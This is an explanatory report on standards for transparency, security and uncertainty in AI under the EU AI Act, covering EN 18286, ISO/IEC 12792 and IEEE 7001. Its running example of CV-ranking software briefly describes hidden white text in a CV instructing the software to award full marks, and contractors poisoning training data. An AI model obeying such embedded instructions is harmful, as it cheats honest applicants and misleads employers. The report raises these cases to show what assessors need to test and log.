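# Standards for transparency, security and uncertainty communication in AI systems

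## What technical standards are and who writes them for AI

A technical standard is an agreed document that sets out how to build, test, describe or manage something. Engineers have used standards for screw threads and plugs for more than a century, and committees have been writing them for artificial intelligence (AI) since the late 2010s. The European standards bodies share a formal definition, published in CEN-CENELEC's *European Standards*, which mainly requires that the text rest on consensus and that a recognised body has approved it. Consensus does not require unanimity. *Enquiry/Formal Vote*, a guide from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), defines it as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned.

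Most people who depend on an AI system cannot inspect it themselves. A standard gives them, or an inspector acting for them, fixed criteria for assessing the system. They may want to know what the system is and does (transparency), whether it withstands attack (security), and how uncertain its answers are (uncertainty communication).

### Laws, codes of practice and company policies

A technical standard is voluntary until a law or a contract makes it binding. The European Union (EU) connects standards to its laws through harmonised standards. Legislators write only the goal into the law, for instance an appropriate level of cybersecurity. The European Commission, the EU's executive, then sends the standards bodies a standardisation request, a formal order for documents that spell out how to reach the goal. In the recitals of its regulation on standardisation, the European Union (2012) warned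 that legislators should define such goals precisely so that the standards bodies do not misread them.

The benefit of following a harmonised standard is the presumption of conformity. Once the European Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities and courts presume that a product which meets the standard also meets the legal requirements it covers. The Commission describes this as a shift in the burden of proof, because a regulator who doubts the product's conformity has to disprove it. The presumption applies only to the requirements the standard covers, so a standard on record-keeping creates no presumption about cybersecurity. An annex to each cited standard maps its clauses to the requirements of the law. A published standard does not create the presumption until the Commission has reviewed it against the law and cited it.

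*Standard Setting* (Pouget, Holtman and Emborg, 2022) points out that a provider (the party that develops a system and places it on the market) may ignore the standards and interpret the law for itself, with help from lawyers or industry guides. It then loses the presumption of conformity. This loss matters where the law is vague, because the provider has to defend its own reading of each vague word.

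A code of practice is more closely tied to the regulator than a standard is. Under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI, the Commission's AI Office brings together model developers, researchers and civil society groups to write one, and no national standards body votes on it. The amended text of the Act in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lets developers of the most capable general-purpose models rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. A code brings no presumption of conformity. A company policy has even less authority, because a single firm writes it and can change it without anyone else's approval.

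### From proposal to publication

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) share a drafting procedure, and ISO lists the vote required at each stage. When someone proposes a project, the national bodies on the relevant committee have three months to vote on it. It goes ahead if a simple majority agrees and at least five bodies actively support the work and nominate experts. A working group then writes successive drafts. Its members act as independent experts, not as delegates of their countries. The committee comments on the drafts until it reaches consensus.

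ISO then sends the draft international standard (DIS) to all its members for public enquiry. They have three months to collect comments in their countries and vote. The draft passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. Members then hold a final two-month yes-or-no vote under the same approval rules before ISO publishes the standard.

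The second condition can defeat a draft that satisfies the two-thirds rule. The ISO/IEC committee for AI had 31 participating members in December 2020, according to an archived ISO page. If all 31 voted, 21 in favour and 10 against would satisfy the two-thirds rule. If nine other countries also voted, making 40 votes, a single no from those nine would defeat the draft.

In Europe, CEN works with CENELEC, its counterpart for electrical engineering. When they accept a project, their members stop national work on the same subject. Countries cast weighted votes on the draft European standard (prEN) at a stage called the enquiry, and a draft that wins full approval goes straight to publication. Otherwise the committee revises it for a second ballot, the formal vote, after which nobody may change its technical content. Members must then adopt the finished European standard (EN) as their own and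 withdraw any conflicting national standards.

CEN's *Voting policy* requires votes on standards requested by the Commission to be counted twice, once for all members and once for a group labelled "Blue-type Members". If the two counts still conflict after discussion, that group decides. The rule follows a 2022 change in EU law that gave the EU's own national bodies the final decision. The Brussels think tank ECIPE (2023) objected that the change, which aimed to curb the influence of non-EU multinationals, put a productive system at risk.

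Much of the bargaining happens over the enquiry comments. Countries often want opposite changes. According to Pouget and colleagues, a working group can then find a compromise, reject a comment and risk a no in the formal vote, or leave the disputed material out. A gap in a published standard may therefore reflect disagreement among the experts rather than an oversight. The content of a standard also depends a good deal on which experts take part. CEN and CENELEC do not pay them, national committees typically charge a participation fee, and working drafts are confidential. Critics argue that these conditions let well-resourced technology companies dominate.

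### The bodies and their output

| Body | Members | Force of its documents | Free to read? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 | National standards bodies, one per country | Voluntary | Mostly sold |
| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | National bodies of 34 countries | Voluntary for companies; members must adopt each EN; presumption of conformity once the Commission cites it | Mostly sold |
| ETSI (European telecommunications standards) | Companies, public authorities and research organisations, which join directly | Voluntary; ETSI can also write harmonised standards | Yes |
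| IEEE Standards Association (worldwide engineering body) | Individual engineers and companies | Voluntary; no formal authorisation from governments | Mostly sold; some AI ethics standards are free |
| NIST (US National Institute of Standards and Technology) | None; it is a government agency | Voluntary guidance, unless a US rule or contract makes it binding | Yes |
| DIN (Germany) and BSI (United Kingdom) | Companies, associations and public bodies | Voluntary national standards; each body also votes for its country in ISO and CEN | Mostly sold; some DIN SPEC documents are free |

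National bodies also help shape international and European standards. BSI, for example, runs a committee to match each international and European one and settle the British position before each vote. AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance* calls these mirror committees. A German engineer who wants to influence a European AI standard will normally start at DIN, Germany's national body.

SC 42, the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, dates from 2017, and the American national body runs its secretariat. JTC 21 first met in June 2021 under a Danish secretariat. According to CEN-CENELEC, JTC 21 adopts international standards where they suit Europe and writes its own to support EU law. The two committees are in close contact, and ISO lists the European Commission, ETSI and IEEE among the organisations with access to SC 42's documents.

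In July 2026, SC 42 had 44 published standards and 48 in development, and JTC 21 had 18 published and 35 in development. These figures come from *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet on Luxembourg's official quality portal, Portail Qualité. SC 42 has grown fast since December 2020, when it had six published standards and 22 in development.

The totals make the field look somewhat more developed than it is, because they mix documents of different weight. Full standards and technical specifications (TS) can both set requirements, but committees use a TS for subjects that are not yet ready for a full standard. Technical reports (TR) only provide information. Of the five documents that the data sheet lists as JTC 21's major published work, three are technical reports, one concerns the competence of AI ethicists, and the fifth, EN 18286, covers the quality management of AI providers.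 None sets technical requirements for an AI system itself. The European texts on logging, transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity were all still in development.

Price also makes claims of compliance harder to check, because members of the public usually have to buy a standard to find out what a company has promised. In April 2023, SC 42 backed a request to make its terminology standard, ISO/IEC 22989, freely available (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024).

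### Management standards and product standards

A management standard governs an organisation, while a product standard governs what it makes. Examples from CEN-CENELEC are EN ISO 14001, for environmental management, and the EN 71 series, for toy safety. If a toy factory follows ISO 14001, a buyer knows that it has a process for managing its effects on the environment, but not whether a particular doll has parts that a child could swallow, which EN 71 covers.

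AI standards divide in the same way. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, describes a management system for organisations that develop or use AI, and auditors can certify an organisation against it. The draft standard prEN 18282 covers the cybersecurity of AI systems themselves. A company with an exemplary management system could still release a model that anyone can trick, if its managers had reviewed and accepted the risk. Even two management standards may not be interchangeable. The European Commission found that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the quality management that the AI Act requires, so it requested a new European standard. There are also vocabularies, such as ISO/IEC 22989, and test methods, such as the ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks, that other standards can build on.

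### What the AI Act requires of high-risk systems

The AI Act reserves its strictest product requirements for high-risk AI systems, a group that includes software for screening job applicants. The European Union's *Article 15*, the last in the list below, applies to systems of that kind from 2 December 2027. As amended in July 2026, the seven articles come to this:

- Article 9, risk management: the provider must find the risks, reduce them through design as far as is technically feasible, and test the system before sale against metrics and probabilistic thresholds fixed in advance.
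- Article 10, data: training and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and the provider must examine them for bias.
- Article 11, technical documentation: a file that lets authorities assess compliance must exist before the system reaches the market. Smaller companies may use a simplified form.
- Article 12, record-keeping: the system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, which engineers call logging.
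- Article 13, transparency: the deployer (the party that uses the system under its own authority) must receive clear instructions. They cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, its known risks and, when appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people.
- Article 14, human oversight: the people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too readily, override its output and stop it.
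- Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity: the system must reach an appropriate level of all three and keep it. The provider must declare the accuracy, and the system must resist outsiders who try to manipulate it.

The Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC closely follows this list. It covers ten subjects, including quality management and conformity assessment (the procedure for showing that a system meets the requirements), but has no separate item for technical documentation.

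Almost none of these duties specifies a number. They use words such as "appropriate" and "sufficiently", which the standards are supposed to make precise. Pouget and colleagues doubt that AI standards can be as precise as those in older fields. After decades of laboratory experience, a food standard can limit a product's lead content in parts per million. High-risk AI covers too many kinds of product and has too short a history for this, so they expect its standards to prescribe processes that still need expert judgement. That seems right for risk management, but less obviously so for narrower questions, such as how to report a test result.

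### Why an assessor needs all three properties

In the European Union's *Recital 72*, transparency means that the deployer should be able to understand how a high-risk system works. A broader definition is more useful for comparing standards. Under it, a system is transparent if the people who use it, check it or are affected by its decisions can find out what it is and what it does.

Security is the ability to withstand deliberate attack. The AI Act places it next to robustness, the ability to cope with unintended errors and faults. The legal scholar Finck (2025) reads both as resilience against disruptions to a system's performance. A system that copes well with accidents may still fail under attack, because attackers look for its weak spots.

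Uncertainty communication means telling people how uncertain an output or a test result is. Accuracy is the share of test cases a system got right, which does not show which of its current outputs are unreliable. None of the seven articles expressly requires a system to report the uncertainty of a particular output.

Suppose an employer receives 400 applications for a job and buys a system to rank them. The system scores each applicant out of 100, and a recruiter reads only the 20 highest-scoring applications. An assessor working for a regulator or the employer wants to know whether the ranking can be trusted.

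The assessor first reads in the instructions for use that the provider trained the system on past hiring decisions, and that it agreed with experienced recruiters on 85% of 1,000 test applications. From this, the assessor can tell that the score predicts what recruiters would have decided, not who would do the job well.

But the instructions can be complete and true while the ranking is wrong. An applicant might hide a line of white text in a CV that instructs the software to award full marks. An input designed to make a model err is called an adversarial example. Or a contractor might slip doctored records into the training data so that graduates of one university rank highest, which is called data poisoning. An honest description of how the system normally works will reveal neither, so the assessor needs evidence that somebody has attacked the system as a test and recorded what happened.

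Even if the description is honest and the defences hold, the scores may be too imprecise to separate applicants. The applicant in 20th place has 71 points and the one in 21st has 70. If trivial changes in wording can move a score by three points either way, the system cannot tell these two people apart, and a recruiter who sees only the scores cannot know this. The test result is also less certain for smaller groups. If 40 of the 1,000 test applications came from people over 55 and the system got 34 of them right, its accuracy for that group is also 85%, but the 95% confidence interval (a range from a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples) runs from about 71% to 93%. The test includes too few older applicants to rule out that the system is much less accurate for them than the headline figure suggests.

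The assessor also cannot check the properties one at a time and add up the results. A poisoned model can attach 95% confidence to a ranking that an attacker chose. A confidence figure also means little until the provider explains whether it is the probability that a recruiter would pick this person or that this person would do well in the job. An employer who discovers the white-text trick in one CV can find out which earlier rankings it distorted only if the system kept logs.

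## EN 18286, the first harmonised standard under the EU AI Act

EN 18286 sets out how a company that provides AI systems should organise its quality management, meaning the responsibilities, procedures and records that keep its products in line with requirements. In October 2026 it became the first harmonised standard for the AI Act, almost three and a half years after the European Commission first asked for standards on AI.

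### From the request to the Official Journal

The Commission sent that first standardisation request to CEN and CENELEC on 22 May 2023, about a year before the EU adopted the AI Act. It wanted standards that would help minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a September 2025 letter to the Commission's president, this left the two bodies with broader choices as well as technical ones. For example, whether a hiring tool treats older applicants fairly enough is partly a political question, which engineers can't settle by measurement alone.

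In 2025 the Commission replaced the request with a new one, C(2025) 3871, which follows the final text of the Act and expires on 28 February 2027. CEN and CENELEC missed the 2025 deadline for delivering the standards, probably in part because of the quality of the drafts. About a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, and the Commission later told the Ombudsman that they had found faults in the level of detail of the technical requirements, in how the standards fitted together, and in their structure and scope.

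The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC agreed on two exceptional measures at a joint meeting on 14–16 October 2025, aiming to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, the first was to have a small group of experts already active in JTC 21, the joint committee on AI, finish six of the most delayed drafts. The second was to skip the formal vote, which is the second ballot, for any draft that gets a positive result at enquiry. The committee then addresses the enquiry comments in the next version of the standard, which it starts preparing immediately after publication.

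EN 18286 was further along than the delayed drafts and went to public enquiry that autumn. It seems to have had its second ballot after all, since CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists a formal approval vote that closed on 11 June 2026. If so, the fast track will matter more for later standards.

Digital Policy Alert (2026), a tracker of digital regulation, reports that EN 18286 was adopted on 12 July 2026 and cited in the Official Journal on 14 October through Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, an article on the Spanish engineering portal Ingenieros.es.

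### What a provider has to do

The enquiry draft of October 2025 defines quality as meeting regulatory requirements, including at least those of the AI Act, though the published wording may differ. CEN contrasts this with ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, which also takes customers' expectations into account. Under the draft's definition, software that ranks job applicants quickly but breaks the law is of poor quality, even if the employer is happy with it.

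A provider first decides which of its AI systems the quality management system covers and which legal requirements apply to them. It then writes a compliance strategy, which must address the requirements of Articles 9 to 15, data management, monitoring after sale, serious incidents and the quality management system itself.

For each requirement in Articles 9 to 15, the provider may follow a harmonised standard that the Commission has cited, common specifications (technical rules that the Commission adopts), some other standard, or its own technical solution. The draft gives the example of a company that makes AI-enabled fall detectors and relies on a method it developed in-house after a detailed risk assessment. When the Commission cited EN 18286, no other standard had been cited under the Act, so providers had to meet the requirements for the system itself by one of the other routes.

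The definition of harm includes psychological, societal and economic harm, as well as interference with fundamental rights. It covers people other than the provider's customers, and extends to anyone affected by misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. The provider of the CV-ranking software in the earlier example therefore has to consider the rejected applicants. To judge how severe a risk to fundamental rights is, a provider considers how many people it threatens, whether the damage is repairable, and whether those at risk are under 18. The provider does not have to quantify severity.

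The draft is less firm about consulting such people. Annex A describes how to consult interested parties about fundamental rights, but it is informative, meaning that it gives guidance and sets no requirements. According to a note elsewhere, checking for such risks "can include" consultation, testing in real-world conditions and review by independent experts. A provider could probably skip some of these and still claim to follow the standard.

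The draft also took its definitions of harm, risk and severity from prEN 18228, the planned standard on risk management, which was only a working draft in October 2025. Companies that started early were therefore using terms that could still change.

The remaining clauses will be familiar to quality managers. A company that already has a quality management system, for medical devices for example, does not need a separate one for AI. Annexes compare the text with ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 42001. The table applies the draft's clauses to the CV-ranking company, and the two right-hand columns are illustrations.

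| Clauses of the draft | Subjects | What an assessor might find | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Legal requirements, compliance strategy, documents | A list of the applicable articles and the method chosen for each | Whether the methods are adequate |
| 5 to 7 | Management, quality objectives, staff and communication | A manager responsible for compliance, and training records | Whether the staff know how applicants trick such software |
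| 8 | Risk, design, testing, data, environmental sustainability, product documentation | A test procedure and a result of 85% agreement with recruiters | Whether 85% is good enough, and for whom |
| 9 | Operation, suppliers, changes, monitoring, incidents | A procedure for checking data contractors | Whether one of them has already supplied doctored records |
| 10 | Evaluation and improvement | Minutes of a management review | Whether the rankings have become better |

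Annex ZA links the clauses to the requirements of the AI Act that the standard aims to cover. The main one is Article 17, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. The clause on product documentation deals with the subject of Article 11, the technical file for the authorities. An assessor would benefit from reading this annex first, because it sets the limits of the presumption of conformity.

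There is also some doubt about how the presumption applies to Article 17. In a recital of the 2025 request, the European Commission describes the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15, which concern the AI system, while Article 17 concerns the provider. Yet the Commission tested ISO/IEC 42001 against Article 17 before rejecting that standard, so it evidently thinks a standard can create a presumption for Article 17.

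### Why a well-managed provider can still sell a poor system

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* exaggerates when it says the standard "changes everything", but it goes on to describe it more soberly as one of the first building blocks. The European consumer organisation ANEC, which helped to write EN 18286, is also positive. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) presents the standard as a safeguard against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI that covers human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity, among other things. A provider must plan for these, assign responsibility for them and keep records, but these requirements do not specify how secure a system has to be.

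Suppose the CV-ranking company follows every clause. Its quality objectives must be measurable, but the company sets them itself. It could aim for 80% agreement with recruiters, reach 85% and record a success, even if the software does much worse for applicants over 55. It could choose an in-house cybersecurity test that covers stolen passwords but not hidden white text in CVs. It could also file its product documentation on time and in good order while describing the score so vaguely that a recruiter mistakes it for a prediction of job performance.

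An auditor who found these weaknesses could object that the company had chosen unsuitable methods, since the draft requires methods that achieve compliance with the law. But the auditor would have to base the objection on Articles 13 and 15, which use words like "appropriate", rather than on a test or threshold in EN 18286. prEN 18229 for logging and transparency, prEN 18282 for cybersecurity, and separate drafts for accuracy are supposed to fill this gap.

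The same limitation is apparent when EN 18286 is compared with the Commission's checklist for harmonised standards. The checklist includes reproducible tests and requirements on the design and properties of a product rather than the competence or resources of a company. EN 18286 could hardly satisfy the second criterion, because Article 17 regulates the company. That reason does not apply to the standards for Articles 9 to 15, because those articles set requirements for the AI system.

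EN 18286 does give an assessor traceability, which the draft defines as the ability to trace a system's history, including how the provider specified, tested, changed and monitored it. If somebody discovers the white-text trick a year after the sale, a provider with working procedures should be able to say which version was vulnerable and who approved it. The provider also has to consider whether it must report a serious incident. Serious incidents include breaches of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, so a ranking that unlawfully disadvantages older applicants could count even if nobody is physically injured.

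### The later deadlines and the Commission's fallback

The AI Act's high-risk requirements were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 three weeks before that date, which would have left providers almost no time to use it to set up a quality management system.

The EU therefore extended the deadlines. Parliament adopted its position on an amending law on 16 June 2026, and the Council took its decision on 29 June (Council of the EU, 2026). Stand-alone systems in eight listed areas, including employment, now have until 2 December 2027. High-risk AI in products regulated by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices, has until August 2028. Mills (2026) notes in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the duties on risk management, data and human oversight stay the same for the eight areas.

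A recital of the European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the greater-than-expected burden of compliance to the late standards and to member states' delays in setting up supervision and conformity assessment. The original date might therefore have been postponed even if the standards had been on time.

The extra time may be short. A provider that began work on the day EN 18286 was cited has about thirteen and a half months until December 2027. The Commission cited EN 18286 three months after its adoption. If CEN and CENELEC adopt another standard at the end of 2026 and the Commission takes equally long, the citation will come in early April 2027 and leave providers eight months. A provider can start from the published text before then, but it risks the Commission refusing to cite the standard or restricting what the citation covers.

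Under Article 41 of the AI Act, the Commission may adopt common specifications in place of harmonised standards if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline, or deliver standards that do not match the request or pay too little attention to fundamental rights. There must also be no cited standard for the requirement in question and no prospect of one within a reasonable period. A system that follows common specifications has the same presumption of conformity as one that follows a harmonised standard. However, common specifications put more pressure on providers, because a provider that departs from them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

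The missed deadline gives the European Commission one of the grounds it needs to adopt common specifications. But in February 2026 it told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so at that stage, though it would reconsider if the finished standards failed its review. It valued the consensus that standards bodies can achieve between industry and society, and it preferred to fill gaps with guidance. Guidance is quicker to produce but brings no presumption of conformity, so providers would lack the legal certainty they hoped to get from standards.

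Parliament or a member state can still formally object that a cited standard does not fully satisfy the legal requirements. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

### The dispute over speed and secrecy

The main argument for the fast track is that providers have deadlines to meet. Each month the committee spends refining a draft leaves companies one month less to apply it. Smaller companies probably suffer most, since they are less able to pay lawyers to interpret the Act. CEN-CENELEC called the measures exceptional and temporary. It pointed out that JTC 21 had attracted the widest participation ever in European AI standardisation, that the working groups would still see each draft before the enquiry, and that the enquiry would remain open to all national members and stakeholders.

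These safeguards are weaker than the ones they replace. For the six delayed standards, the working groups no longer write the drafts but receive a text from a smaller group "for information and final comments". The enquiry is still a real vote, but its comments have much less effect. A national body that finds a serious flaw must either vote against the whole draft or accept it and hope for a correction in the next edition. If the draft passes and the Commission cites it, providers can rely on the flawed version until a better one appears, and by then they will have spent money adapting to it. A quick second edition would limit the damage, but this committee has been slow so far.

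In a separate dispute, Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large technology companies dominated the work and that the Commission had failed to make the process transparent. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name the clients they represent, open up minutes and working documents, and ensure a better balance of interests.

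The group relied on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court expected the Commission to monitor the drafting of harmonised standards in detail. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The campaigners reasoned that if private committees write part of the law, they should work as openly as other lawmakers.

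The European Commission accepted that it had to monitor the process and said that seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act. They attended meetings, explained the law and commented on drafts, but did not write them or vote. The Commission considered the technical content the responsibility of the standards bodies, which are private organisations.

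The Commission argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only once it is cited, and that releasing drafts or minutes would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. This position is consistent with the 2024 judgment but does little to meet the complaint about secrecy, because the public can no longer influence a text once it becomes law. The Commission did acknowledge that it must disclose standards that form part of EU law. Since 14 October 2026 that should include EN 18286, which people otherwise have to buy.

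The evidence on industry dominance is thin on both sides. The Commission cited a questionnaire from March 2025 in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. The results are on a platform that requires a login. An independent expert may be a consultant with industry clients, and the campaigners wanted to find out whether that was so. The platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and the code of conduct restricts participants from revealing who the others work for. Even a reliable headcount would not settle whether industry dominates, because experts whose employers pay for their time can do more of the drafting.

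There is better evidence that other interests have a place in the committee. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller companies, leads the working group responsible for quality management, risk management and conformity assessment. The European Trade Union Confederation chairs the task group on inclusiveness, and ANEC has experts in all the working groups. The EU helps pay for this through operating grants that average €1.37 million a year for ANEC and €366,000 for the trade union body, although these cover all their standards work, not just AI. The environmental organisation ECOS also follows the committee but seems to take little part in technical discussions.

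The Commission decided against applying the rules for its own expert groups to the committee. Those rules require experts to declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider and deprive the committee of much of its technical knowledge. This is a good reason not to ban such experts, but a much weaker reason to keep their employers' names from the public.

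The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was satisfied with the Commission's account of its monitoring but not with the position on transparency. In her letter of 30 April, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), she noted that the Court has not ruled on whether the public interest also extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to discuss what legal means the Commission could use to demand more openness.

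Anjinho decided case 1974/2025/MIK on 25 November 2026. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), Anjinho found no maladministration. The Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account, meaningfully reviewed standards before approving them, and was working to involve civil society more. Anjinho still encouraged the Commission to use its available means to make the bodies more transparent, and made a series of suggestions.

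The suggestions are not binding, but the Commission may be able to take them up as part of a wider reform, since it had already proposed changes to European standardisation in October 2026. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) lists the aims as faster work and better representation of smaller companies. Faster work could make openness harder to achieve if it leaves more of the drafting to small groups.

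## ISO/IEC 12792 and IEEE 7001 on describing how transparent a system is

A provider can follow EN 18286 and still describe its software so vaguely that buyers misread the output. ISO/IEC 12792 and IEEE 7001 cover how to describe a system. ISO/IEC 12792 is a taxonomy of the information people might need about an AI system. IEEE 7001 grades a system from 0 to 5 on how much it reveals to each of five groups of people. Both are voluntary, and in October 2026 neither gave providers a presumption of conformity.

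### The taxonomy in ISO/IEC 12792

SC 42 wrote ISO/IEC 12792, *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems*, with JTC 21 and published it in November 2025. It is now also a European standard, EN ISO/IEC 12792. The taxonomy defines a system as transparent if stakeholders receive relevant information about it, and it is meant to give them a common vocabulary. Without one, if a software company uses "limitations" to mean slow response times, a customer who expects the word to cover weak results for older applicants will misread the document.

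The taxonomy has four levels. The table applies them to the CV-ranking software from the earlier example, and the two right-hand columns are illustrations.

| Level | Kinds of information | For the CV-ranking software | Who would need it most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Effects on society, including labour practices and consumer needs; environmental effects | How the software changes recruiters' work; its energy use | Trade unions, applicants, public authorities |
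| System | Intended, recommended and precluded uses; limitations; governance; inputs, outputs and logging; test results | The score predicts recruiters' decisions, not job performance; 85% agreement in tests | Employers, recruiters, auditors |
| Model | Type of technology, training procedure, data used, dependence on other models, correctness | Which parts of a CV affect the score; whether another company's language model reads the text | Engineers, auditors |
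| Dataset | Origin, properties, biases, preparation and maintenance | Which employers supplied the past hiring decisions; how many applicants were over 55 | Developers who reuse the data, auditors |

The draft of ISO/IEC's *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2024) gives datasets their own level because developers can reuse the same data in several systems. The standard also explains how each item relates to different stakeholders' aims. For example, a customer needs to judge whether the system suits their situation, and an auditor needs to check whether it meets a set of requirements. An employer could therefore start with the precluded uses and leave the training procedure to the auditor.

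The published edition has a separate clause on constraints on disclosure, which the draft did not. Such constraints matter for the CV-ranking software because applicants could manipulate their scores if the provider told them exactly which phrases raise a score.

SC 42 is working on a companion document, ISO/IEC 42102. The draft contains descriptors for an AI system's methods and capabilities, according to CEN's *Framework for characterizing AI system methods and capabilities* (2026). Lithuania's standards body took comments on the draft from 26 June to 21 August 2026. ISO/IEC 12792 already has a heading for capabilities, and shared descriptors could make the entries under it easier to compare, since one provider may write "understands CVs" where another writes "extracts dates and job titles" for the same capability.

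The taxonomy makes documents comparable but does not seem to set a minimum for disclosure. According to the draft, all four levels "can be considered" for a given system, and in ISO's drafting language "can" expresses a possibility, while "shall" expresses a requirement. Suppose one vendor describes the biases in its hiring data over three pages and a competitor writes a single sentence. A buyer with both documents will find the weak entry quickly because the headings match, but can't show from the taxonomy alone that the competitor has disclosed too little. ISO/IEC intends the standard partly as a basis for more specific ones, which could set minimums for a technology, an industry or a region.

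### Groups and levels in IEEE 7001

IEEE 7001-2021 sets a minimum for transparency and applies to all autonomous systems, both machines such as care robots and software such as medical diagnosis systems. The standard is 54 pages long, according to IEEE's *Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (2021), and is free to read, whereas ISO charges 181 Swiss francs for ISO/IEC 12792.

Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe the draft that they helped to write. It defines transparency as a transfer of information to a stakeholder. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of a decision or action, and in a form that is meaningful to that person. The draft distinguishes five groups:

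- Users need to understand what the system is doing and why.
- The general public and bystanders should at least be able to tell that they are dealing with a machine. Higher levels add warnings and information about the data it collects.
- Safety certifiers need evidence of how the designer tested the system. At higher levels they may need the source code and everything required to repeat the tests.
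- Accident investigators need records of what happened.
- Lawyers and expert witnesses need to interpret the investigators' findings, and may also want evidence of quality management or an ethical risk assessment.

Each group has its own scale, and a system can score well on one and badly on another. The table gives the drafters' shortened version for robots, and the published wording may differ.

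| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A recorder that captures and plays back the situation around the robot |
| 2 | An interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's movements |
| 3 | A function that answers "why did you just do that?" | The same log in an open or industry-standard format, with the robot's main decisions |
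| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if …?" | The reasons for those decisions as well |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools that help investigators visualise the log |

In IEEE 7001, the transparency levels for investigators are cumulative, so a system at level 4 also satisfies levels 1 to 3. The levels for users are not cumulative, so a designer can provide a simulation instead of a manual. At each level, the assessor only has to decide whether the system demonstrably has the required property.

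The drafters set level 1 at what they would expect from a well-designed system of the time, and made the higher levels more demanding than current practice. According to the IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, event recorders in driverless cars showed investigators what went wrong but not why. To learn why, an investigator would need the reasons that level 4 requires.

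One use of the draft is to score an existing system in a System Transparency Assessment. The worked example is RoboTED, a fictional talking teddy bear. It reaches level 1 for the public because it announces that it is a robot when it wakes up, and levels 1 and 2 for users because the maker supplies a manual and an interactive online guide. Its level 2 score for investigators assumes that the maker adds a data logger, which an earlier risk assessment had found missing.

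A company can also choose levels in a System Transparency Specification before it builds anything. The drafters' example is nextVac, a fictional maker of robot vacuum cleaners that wants to sell to hospitals. It chooses level 3 for investigators, which requires the robot to log its main decisions. It rejects levels 4 and 5 because the robot has few behaviours and does not learn. The company has to write down why it considers more transparency unnecessary, which is probably the most useful part of the exercise because a hospital can then challenge its reasons.

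To comply, a system only has to reach level 1 for a single group. The drafters accept that just stating "system x is compliant" would be misleading, and they want companies to report the result for every group. An ethical risk assessment should determine which levels are adequate.

### Scoring the CV-ranking software

Suppose the provider of the CV-ranking software supplies clear instructions for use. For each CV, the software stores the content it extracted, the recruiter's settings, the score and the time, all in the provider's own file format. It gives no reasons for its scores.

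The software reaches level 1 for its users, the recruiters. Its instructions serve as the manual, provided that they explain how the software treats different kinds of CV. It lacks the simulation needed for level 2 and the "why" function needed for level 3.

Level 4 is harder to judge. If a recruiter can edit a CV and see the new score, one assessor might count this as an answer to "what would you do if …?" and award levels 1 and 4. Another might object that a score alone does not help the recruiter understand the system. The test is supposed to simply check whether an answer is present, but here the result depends on what the assessor accepts as an answer.

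For investigators, the software reaches level 2. The stored CVs and settings correspond to a robot's sensor inputs and user commands, and the scores to its movements. It misses level 3 because the format is proprietary. With a level 2 log, investigators can find other CVs that contain the white-text instruction, as long as the log holds the text the software read and not just an image of the page, but they can't tell how much the instruction raised each score.

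Rejected applicants fare worst. They do not operate the software, so they probably count as members of the general public. Telling them that software ranks the applications would satisfy level 1. The higher levels that Winfield and colleagues describe for the public concern data collection, so a rejected applicant could receive every notice and still not learn why their score was low.

A company can also meet a level with information that nobody uses. A 300-page manual can earn level 1 even if every recruiter ignores it, because the check does not cover whether people open or understand it. More information can even do harm. The drafters cite research in which explanations made people overconfident in a model, and they acknowledge that transparency can conflict with security and privacy.

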